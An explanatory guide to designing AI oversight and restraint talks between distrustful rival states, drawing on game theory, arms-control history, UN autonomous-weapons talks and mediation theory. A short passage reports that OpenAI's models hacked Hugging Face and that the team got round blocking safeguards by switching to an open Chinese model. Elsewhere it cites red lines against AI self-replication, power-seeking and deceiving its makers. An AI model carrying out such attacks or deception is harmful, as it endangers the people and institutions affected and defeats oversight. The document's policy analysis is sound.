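# How to Structure Talks on Shared AI Oversight Between Rivals Who Distrust Each Other

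## Why rivals who would gain from restraint fail to agree on it

In negotiations between AI rivals, governments or the companies that build the most capable AI systems try to agree on limits to their own work or on ways of checking one another's. They face a problem that arms control negotiators have long known. Each side thinks the technology it is developing could harm everyone and would prefer that both slow down, but carries on because it expects the other to. Most writers have in mind the United States and China. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the two countries' presidents agreed in November 2026 to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, with no word yet on their content. Political scientists and game theorists have explained fairly precisely why such rivals fail to agree, and their work also helps identify what talks would have to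 change.

### Oversight and restraint, states and companies

Shared oversight means that rivals let each other, or a third party, see and check agreed parts of their AI work. Restraint means committing to stop, slow or limit some AI development or use. Pacing is a mild form of restraint that slows the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

A single proposal often combines oversight with restraint. In The Indian Express, Poe Zhao's analysis *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants an independent evaluator inside each AI lab with continuing access to training, and checkpoints that take effect once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The evaluator is a form of oversight, while the checkpoints are a form of restraint. A column in The Korea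 Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), argues that Washington and Beijing should seek visibility rather than a package deal. Each side should learn enough about what the other fears from AI, and how it is responding, that suspicion is no longer an excuse to speed up. Visibility is easier to ask for than restraint, but whether it is enough depends on why the rivals are racing. Learning more about a rival changes what each side expects it to do, but may not change what each side stands to gain by beating it.

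Agreement also depends on who is negotiating. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes simulation games in which races arose between companies alone, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. Races between companies alone arose especially when governments let developers act freely and ignored the risks. A company can make commitments only for itself, and competition law limits what it can agree with rivals. A government can bind every developer on its territory, but must then answer to the other government for all of them.

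Agreements among developers and agreements between governments are each fragile without some agreement at the other level. Suppose State A has three frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models. State B has two, and A's best models are eight months ahead of B's. If A's developers agree among themselves to slow down, B's will start to catch up, and A's government will probably press its own developers to speed up again. If instead the two governments agree to slow down and one of A's developers quietly carries on, B will conclude that A cheated, whether or not A's government knew.

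### The security dilemma

A and B can end up racing even if nobody in either state wants to dominate the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. In one of his examples, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. AI can also serve both defense and attack. If State A trains a model to find the flaws in its own networks before an attacker does, State B will see that the model can find flaws in its networks too.

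The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not notice it. Jervis describes a state that assumes its rival knows it is peaceful, and so takes every objection from the rival as proof of hostility. The reception of Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing shows how rivals can read the same policy differently. The essay asked for both cooperation with China and continued American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. An American reader could see the chip controls as a way to gain time for safety work. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his remarks "packed with containment provisions targeting China", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

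Still, the security dilemma explains fear better than it explains failed bargaining, as Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting, and the threat that one state's safety poses to another doesn't explain why they fail to reach it. Fearon wrote about war, but an AI race is also wasteful. It uses up money and, if the fears are right, adds to a danger that both sides share, so something must be stopping A and B from agreeing to avoid it.

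### Two obstacles to a bargain

Fearon's first answer is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. State B knows that A is ahead but not by how much. A may get better terms by convincing B that the lead is eighteen months, and B may get better terms by convincing A that it has shrunk to three. Each side therefore discounts what the other says, even when it is true. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models one consequence. Uncertainty about how close the rival is pushes a developer to deploy early, while a leader with reliable evidence that the rival will stay incapable for a long time can wait and put safety first.

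Opening AI labs to a rival would provide evidence of compliance, but it could also threaten the security of the side that opens them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that this conflict between transparency and security makes arms control rare.

The second obstacle is the commitment problem. A deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can enforce it. State A might promise to share the benefits and leave B alone if it reaches a decisive lead. B cannot hold A to this promise once A has the lead, so B may prefer to race, or to sabotage A's data centres, while it still can. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's scheme and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information as a cause of pre-emptive war.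 Jervis adds that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

In Gan's model of a pause between two AI powers, the temptation to cheat grows as the pause goes on. AI models stop improving, but the stock of chips and data centres keeps growing, so a side that restarts in secret moves faster than it would have at the beginning. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. Once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs more than the pause is worth to the parties, and the model no longer supports a voluntary agreement. Gan took the inputs from a scenario and from assumptions, so the exact months deserve little weight. The direction of the effect is more believable, as long as computing power keeps growing.

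Fearon also considers whether rivals fail to agree because the stakes cannot be divided, but he finds this explanation less compelling because side payments and links to other issues usually make some division possible. The benefits of AI supremacy can be shared even if supremacy itself looks indivisible. But if A offers B a share, B cannot be sure that A will deliver it, which is the commitment problem again.

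### The assurance game

A small game puts numbers on these fears. An assurance game is one in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Jervis uses the older name, the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who all eat well if they trap a stag together and go hungry if one of them runs off after a rabbit. Take these payoffs for State A, with the same payoffs for B in the mirror-image position:

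| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A believes that B will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint gives A 4 if B also restrains and 0 if B races, so its expected value is 4*p*. Racing gives A 3 if B restrains and 2 if B races, so its expected value is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. At a probability of 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. If B thinks the same of A, both race and each gets 2, although both wanted the 4 and neither wanted to exploit the other.

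In general, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*). *L* is what a side loses by showing restraint when the other races, here 2 − 0 = 2, and *G* is what it gains by showing restraint when the other does too, here 4 − 3 = 1.

Early detection affects *L*. If A learns quickly that B has started racing, A can restart before the damage is complete, and its worst payoff rises from 0 to 1. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, while racing is still worth 2 + *p*. The threshold therefore falls to 1/2, so A needs less trust in B even though B is no more trustworthy. This fits Jervis's view that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, because a side that can survive a betrayal can wait and see what the other does. He cites the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate a Soviet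 lead, while its advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

People may need more trust to cooperate than the calculations imply. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had laboratory subjects play a two-round game devised by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Some players prefer mutual cooperation, others prefer to exploit a cooperator, and no player knows which kind the other is; "trust" is the probability that the other is the cooperative kind. In Kydd's theory, two cooperative players can always reassure each other if the first round has the right stakes, however little they trust each other at the start. The subjects responded to cooperative signals as the theory predicts, but they cooperated significantly less often than it predicts, and low initial trust made reassurance much harder. Governments may behave differently from laboratory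 subjects, but it still seems wise to treat a trust level of 1/2 or 2/3 as a minimum.

### When winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the worst payoff returns to 0, restraint is still worth 4*p*, but racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would pay only if *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Raising the worst payoff to 1 does not change this, because restraint is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is 1 less than racing at every level of trust.

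Rivals who see AI as winner-takes-all are in this second game. Visits and statements of good intent affect *p*, but no value of *p* is high enough to make restraint the better choice. Talks between such rivals must change payoffs as well as beliefs.

Detection can do so if the other side responds to it. Suppose that B catches a racing A in time with probability *q*, and then races too, so that both end up with 2. Racing against a restrainer is now worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q* on average, which falls below 4 once *q* exceeds 1/3. At *q* = 1/2 it is worth 3.5, the payoff for restraining against a racer has risen to 1, and the two sides are back in an assurance game. Trust matters again, because each side still needs to believe that the other will restrain with probability above 2/3 before restraint is its better choice. In Gan's model too, monitoring can make a pause supportable, but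 mutual racing remains a possible outcome.

Repetition can also encourage cooperation. Jervis notes that if the same players meet indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the stag hunt, because betrayal today means losing cooperation later. But repetition gives little reassurance to someone who expects no later round because the first artificial superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will end the contest.

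According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which treats safety among rival companies as a collective action problem, every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. The arithmetic above shows that some adjustments that solve a stag hunt do not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which game the AI powers are in

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues from the racers' own premises that the race is an assurance game. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that powerful would also endanger the state that built it, and the few people who controlled it could overturn their own country's democracy. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

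They also show why such a state might build it anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not, and counts either as the worst outcome. It would build the system, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, so its decision depends on what it believes about China. The argument does not apply to a government that thinks control will be easy and a preventive attack unlikely.

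*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the opposite reading. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. If safety work slows capability growth, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety work to the minimum. The paper justifies this formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a future one. Governments may well think this way, but the formula has no term for harm that both sides would share, so the result follows largely from what the model assumes states value.

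*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when rival states race and when they pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how large the lead is, how much the winner gains, and how uncertain the technology is. When the harm from losing control is very high, both states pause voluntarily. When it is lower, they may be in an assurance game, and when it is lower still, they race, especially if they are nearly level. The leader may also pause while the follower, seeing a small chance to overtake, does not, which is a risk for State A with its eight-month lead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, though they think rising fear of AI is widening it. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated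 with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

Greater fear of a race does not always help rivals agree on restraint. Jervis points out that if a race becomes the worst outcome for both sides, but each is still tempted to race while the other holds back, the game becomes Chicken. Each side then tries to look determined to race so that the other will give way.

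Statements by officials and their advisers give mixed evidence. Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", which describes the second game. His adviser David Sacks told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press. His complaint is about *p* and detection, and good verification would answer it. On the Chinese side, *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that companies short of computing power think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, that policymakers seem to agree, and that the companies want to close the gap with American models. A slowdown would then protect China from a danger it considers remote. Yet an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin once the United States showed that safety rules work on its own companies. A conditional cooperator would write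 that, but so might a government that meant to exploit the deal, because the statement doesn't commit it to anything.

One government may prefer mutual restraint while the other would rather race ahead as its rival holds back. In Yoder and Haynes's model, when two such players meet, the only stable outcome is that both defect. A government that prefers mutual restraint but distrusts its rival will also race, so from outside it looks just like one that wants to exploit its rival's restraint. It is safer to design talks for governments that would exploit restraint, since measures strong enough for them also work for those that only lack trust. However, these measures require more intrusive checks, which a government will resist if it fears exposure.

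### The designer's tasks

The designer of talks between A and B first decides who takes part (the two governments, some or all of the five developers, or other states as well), in what forum, and under what voting rule. The designer then decides whether a mediator should carry proposals between the parties and which neutral technical body should establish the facts that neither side will accept from the other. The developers need a lawful way to talk among themselves, because the governments will be making promises about the developers' conduct. Next, the designer chooses first items that should be worth having even if nothing follows. The parties must then find terms that A will accept although it is ahead and B will accept although it is behind, and divide the deal into steps small enough that either side could survive a betrayal at any one of them. Steps that put more at risk need more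 verification. Before the first step, A and B also need to agree on what happens if one accuses the other of cheating, the talks stall, or one wants to leave.

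## Choosing the parties, the forum and the voting rule

State A and State B could start talks alone and let others join later. Alternatively, each could first agree on terms with its allies, or the two could take the problem straight to a forum open to every state.

| | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage | Who can wreck it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small core that widens | Fast | Weak at first, because outsiders had no say | The main racers | A capable developer or chip supplier outside the core |
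| Allies first | Fast, because members already agree on much | Strong among members, weak with the rival | One side of the race | The rival, by racing on or forming its own bloc |
| Universal forum | Slow | Strongest | Nearly everyone, on paper | A leading power that stays away or ignores the result |

### A core, a coalition or everyone

The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere began with three states. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks, and more than a hundred other states later joined. France and China stayed out and carried out atmospheric tests, China until 1980. The ban still held, probably because neither was close to overtaking the two superpowers.

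The United States began with its allies to protect its AI supply chains. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times report, gives the number of signatories as nine rather than ten. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks behind it. The reported terms don't limit the signatories' own AI development or open it to inspection, so the pact provides no shared oversight.

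The declaration does show how fast a coalition of allies can grow. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind it, was less than a year old, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands would be an important signatory because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

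The pact also shows how a rival sees such a coalition. The text does not name China but refers to "hostile actors" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". In July, China had launched its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Allies who control chips give State A something to trade in later talks. But if A and B each build a bloc that excludes the other, neither learns anything about what the other is training.

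In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies meant for everyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on what researchers know about AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither can bind a state, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still be useful to A and B, since each could accept its findings without appearing to accept the other's. But American support is doubtful. The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, and Roytburg reports that Trump told the Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

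### Who has to be bound

An agreement has to bind a party from the start if the others would not maintain their restraint while that party kept racing. Otherwise, the party can join later.

All three of A's developers fail the test, because any of them could continue and extend A's lead while B made no progress. B's first developer also fails, because it would catch up with A if it alone continued. None of the four needs to join the talks if its government is able and willing to bind it.

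B's second developer, B2, is a harder case because it releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If B2 keeps racing, anyone with enough chips can build on its progress. Suppose its latest release matches B's best model, which is eight months behind A's, and that A and B both agree to stop. State C has plenty of chips but no good model of its own. It downloads B2's release and improves it at half the speed at which A and B were advancing. C passes B almost at once. After 12 months it has made six months' worth of progress and is two months behind A, and after 16 months it is level with A.

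A could therefore leave C out of a one-year pause, but B probably could not unless C were a close ally. Both would need C in a two-year pause. The numbers are invented, but they show that the list of necessary parties depends on how long the restraint is meant to last and which side is asking. They also show why timing matters with B2. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so A should ask B2 to hold back new releases above an agreed capability level while the talks continue.

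B may resist, because open models win it friends. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the UN Security Council that nobody should use safety rules as "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, argued to the Council that open models help with defence. When OpenAI's models hacked his company in the summer of 2026, his team tried to fight back with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. States and companies that depend on B2's models mostly cannot race, so the agreement need not bind them. They could still encourage B2 to hold out, but they would have much less reason to do so if B2 could go on publishing weaker models.

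The result of the test can also change after the parties sign. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland all joined between 2003 and 2012. In 2025 all five gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. A and B would do well to repeat the test at fixed intervals.

### Consensus and the autonomous weapons talks

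The parties need a rule for making decisions. The longest-running test of consensus on AI is the effort to regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the convention has 128 parties and any one of them can block a decision.

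The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian. That claim leaves out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. In December 2021, the review conference sent autonomous weapons back to an expert group after Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits. Switzerland complained at the time that some countries were abusing the consensus rule, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

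The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, though not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But on the first day Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. By mid-week the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

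*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the conference's draft changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". During Friday night, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 a.m., the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years.

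Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president also said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Løvold jointly blames the United States and Russia, while diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia obstructed on purpose and that the American delegates wanted a compromise.

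The result was small, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The expert group can recommend such an instrument, but any single party can then block it.

Consensus is difficult in large groups even when almost everyone is willing. Suppose each party has a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, whatever the others do. Two parties will agree 98 percent of the time and ten parties about 90 percent, but 128 parties only about 28 percent. Real governments do watch one another, and a state that dislikes a text can stay silent and leave Russia to object.

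Majority voting produced a very different result on the same issue. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. After Geneva, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". States did this in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions through a treaty negotiated outside the convention.

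A majority can adopt a text, but it can't make the minority join. In 1996 India blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it. Several still haven't, so it is not in force 30 years later.

Campaigners reply that a treaty without the main military powers can still make a weapon disreputable, as the mine ban did for a long time. That may be right for autonomous weapons, but the approach seems much less likely to work for limits on frontier AI, where the states most likely to vote no are the ones whose restraint the others need. If State A voted against a limit on training and State B obeyed it, B would fall further behind.

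A better rule for A and B would give a veto only to parties that fail the test above. The two governments would each have a veto anyway, since either can walk out. Once others join, a qualified majority could settle technical matters, such as which capability level triggers a check. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a somewhat similar rule. Its parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers if two-thirds agree, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the new limits bind all parties.

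### Approval at home

Delegates in Geneva told Løvold that Russia was playing a "two-level game". The head of its delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. "Two-level game" is a term from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiators as bargaining with foreign governments at one table while, at a second, they seek approval from whoever can block the deal at home, such as a legislature, an army or a ruling party. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

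Suppose A and B are discussing how long to pause. A would lose some of its lead, so its legislature will approve at most six months. B's leadership thinks a pause of less than four months is not worth opening its labs for. Any pause between four and six months can pass in both countries. If an election in A lowers its limit to three months, no deal can pass, even if both negotiators still want one.

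Putnam also noticed that a small win-set can help a negotiator. If A's envoy convinces B that the legislature will accept no more than four and a half months, B may settle for that. B cannot easily tell whether the claim is true, and the same goes for the Russian delegate's missing instructions. This is Fearon's problem of private information again. If A's envoy claims a maximum of four months and B's envoy claims a minimum of five, they may miss a deal that both capitals would have approved.

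A negotiator can also promise in good faith and then fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. An American president, for example, needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can easily drop it. B therefore has reason to ask early who in A could block the deal, and to prefer first terms that need no vote.

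Domestic politics can also help a deal. Putnam's main case is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each capital, a faction already wanted the policy foreigners were asking for and used the summit to win the argument at home. AI has such factions too. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules in September 2026, the same week Trump rejected international control. Roytburg reports that Trump's Treasury secretary was meanwhile proposing that the United States and China notify each other of serious AI incidents. A notification line may be about the most that the American win-set allowed at that point.

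### Unofficial talks and how their results travel

Officials who need instructions even to mention negotiating cannot easily explore new ideas. Diplomats therefore distinguish three kinds of talks. Track 1 is between officials, who can commit their governments. Track 2 is between private experts, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit anyone. Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts together. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, and can hear or suggest a proposal without it counting as their government's.

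Participants brief officials on the results when they get home, and some later take government posts or join advisory committees. Officials may also copy a definition or a technical design from a joint statement, and they can tell the organisers which technical questions are holding up the formal talks.

The Pugwash conferences brought together Soviet and Western scientists during the Cold War, and one of their proposals can be traced unusually clearly into government negotiations. In London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

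For AI, the best-known Track 2 series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened it with two leading Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about their ability to do any of these things. In Venice that September they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that others could verify.

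It is hard to show that governments took any of this up. The closest match is the incident notification that Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026, two years after the Venice statement asked for something similar. VOA reported that it was not yet operational by mid-November. A government could also easily think of a crisis line without help from scientists. Roytburg points to another echo in Xi's statement at the White House that AI must always be "under human control", made a day after Bengio told the Security Council that it must remain "under our control". But Chinese ethical norms for AI used almost the same phrase in 2021, two years before the dialogues began. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee that issued those norms, later signed statements from the dialogues, so the scientists may have taken the wording from the Chinese government.

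The movement of people is easier to document. Besides Xue, Bengio has co-chaired the UN's scientific panel. Shared membership gives the dialogues useful access to governments, but access is weaker evidence of influence than a proposal that officials demonstrably used. The red lines also did not bind any developer, and the Hugging Face attack came at least close to crossing the one on cyberattacks. Organisers of future rounds could ask officials on both sides for specific technical questions beforehand, then record what each government did with the answers.

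## Using mediators and neutral technical bodies

Experts in unofficial talks can suggest what A and B might agree on, but they usually cannot find out what either government would really accept or whether it is keeping its word. The two governments can turn to outsiders for those jobs. A mediator helps rivals negotiate, while a neutral technical body establishes facts or runs checks and stays out of bargaining over terms.

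### What each outsider can do

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three roles for mediators: facilitating communication between the parties, formulating possible agreements, and manipulating the parties through sanctions or rewards.

A mediator who carries messages can help when two governments refuse to meet, or when one wants to test an idea without appearing to offer it. This does much less to help either government learn what the other is concealing. Kydd points out in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a government that gains by exaggerating its readiness to walk out will exaggerate to the mediator too. Fey and Ramsay likewise argue, in a 2010 article on shuttle diplomacy, that a mediator who knows only what the parties say adds nothing by passing it on.

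A mediator's draft helps when both sides would accept an agreement but neither dares to propose it. In the case of the pause, both capitals would have approved four to six months. A mediator could have written five months into a draft and asked each envoy what was wrong with it, so that neither had to reveal a limit. An outsider's draft also gives leaders political cover at home for an unpopular concession, a benefit listed in The National's *The Mediation Dilemma*, a review of a book by the political scientist Kyle Beardsley. But no draft can help if there are no terms that both capitals would approve.

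Rewards and penalties can change what each side gains by racing, so they can help even where a rival would rather win alone than share restraint. But few outsiders can offer or threaten anything that would sway the United States or China. Bercovitch and Lee (2003) also stress in *Mediating International Conflicts* that mediation is non-binding and gives the mediator no authority over compliance.

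A neutral technical body might establish facts such as how far B's best model trails A's, or whether a data centre has been idle. It cannot tell A what B's next leader will do, so the commitment problem remains. A mediator should not normally do this job as well, because anyone who badly wants an agreement has a reason to play down an awkward finding.

### Why A may ignore a mediator who only wants peace

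After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. His envoy told Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri answered that it would not. The warning was true, but Haig admitted that he sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the same warning even if it had been false.

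Kydd argues that a mediator who favours neither side faces the same disbelief. In his model, one side is content with the status quo and the other may be willing to fight to change it. His illustrative numbers can also describe a dispute between A and B over a supply of chips. A has 60 percent of the chips and B has 40. If the talks collapse, the resulting struggle would on average leave A with 40 percent and B with 60. It would also do A damage equivalent to losing 30 percentage points of the supply. The damage to B could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points, and only B knows how much. B prefers a struggle to the present division if its damage would be below 20 points, and there is an even chance of that.

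The mediator has a source on whether B is willing to walk out, and the source is right 60 percent of the time. If the mediator reports that B will probably accept the present division, A's best offer raises B's share to 50 percent and leaves a 20 percent risk of collapse. If the mediator says that B is ready to walk out, A offers about 58 percent. When the source has indicated that B will probably accept the present division, this lie cuts the risk of collapse from 20 percent to about 3 percent. A mediator who cares only about avoiding a collapse will therefore say that B is ready to walk out whatever the source reports. A can work this out, so it ignores the message.

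A mediator who also wants A to keep its chips has a reason not to exaggerate. If the mediator minds a collapse as much as A does, Kydd's formulas imply that it must care about A's share at least 78 percent as much as A does. A mediator who cares more than about 138 percent as much would hide a real threat to spare A a concession. If the mediator minds a collapse less, the required bias shrinks in proportion.

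In this example, honest advice helps A target its offers better but doesn't make the talks less likely to collapse, although Kydd concludes that mediation makes conflict less likely. Without advice, A would offer 55 percent, with a 12.5 percent risk of collapse. With honest advice, the risk is 20 percent after one report and 5 percent after the other. The two reports are equally likely, so the average risk is still 12.5 percent. Honest advice does lower the risk if A was so sure of B's patience that it would otherwise have offered nothing.

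Kydd's example of success is the Kosovo war of 1999, when a Russian envoy helped persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept NATO's terms. Russia sided with Serbia, so Serbia could believe a Russian warning that NATO was preparing to invade. Kydd also mentions a competing account, in which Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic and the threat of invasion mattered little. He cites a study of crises from 1918 to 1988, which found that the challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally, as the model predicts. But many of those mediators were great powers, and they may have influenced their allies through rewards and threats rather than advice.

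### Vouching for both sides

A may also need to know whether B would keep a bargain, which depends on B's trustworthiness rather than its readiness to fight. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), a working paper that seems to be the basis of Kydd's 2006 article *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, models this second problem. In its model, a mediator biased towards either side cannot build trust between them in a single encounter, which looks like the opposite of the answer to the first problem.

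Each player is either a cooperator or an exploiter, as in the game that Yoder and Haynes tested. The mediator has some evidence about each player and tells the other what it has found. It gets 1 point if both players restrain themselves and 0 if both race. We assume that player A races unless the mediator vouches for player B.

If the evidence gives B only a 40 percent chance of keeping its word, a mediator who doesn't mind seeing A cheated expects 0.4 points from vouching for B and 0 from warning A, so it vouches. It would vouch for anyone, so A learns nothing from its advice. A mediator who loses 2 points whenever A is cheated expects 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 points from vouching, so it warns A instead. If the evidence gives B an 80 percent chance, this mediator expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points from vouching, so it vouches. A can use this mediator's advice because it depends on the evidence.

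Kydd calls such a mediator exploitation averse, meaning it would prefer no deal to one in which either side cheats the other. A mediator friendly to A meets only half of this condition, so A can believe what it says about B, but B cannot believe what it says about A.

The two answers differ partly because the mediators have different jobs. In the 2003 model, the mediator has to convince only one side, and needs to share that side's dislike of needless concessions. In the 2005 model, it has to convince both sides that the other is safe. Mediators in the 2003 model either lean towards a party or are indifferent to the terms. The 2005 model adds a third kind, who wants a moderate settlement and is, in Kydd's words, "in a sense biased towards both sides". A mediator who wants an agreement above all else fails in both models.

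Even a moderately biased mediator may prefer to stay honest if it values future work enough and the parties will permanently drop it for vouching for someone who then cheats. Kydd contrasts President Clinton, who had much to gain from one success at Camp David in 2000 and little prospect of mediating anything comparable later, with the Scandinavian states, which mediate repeatedly.

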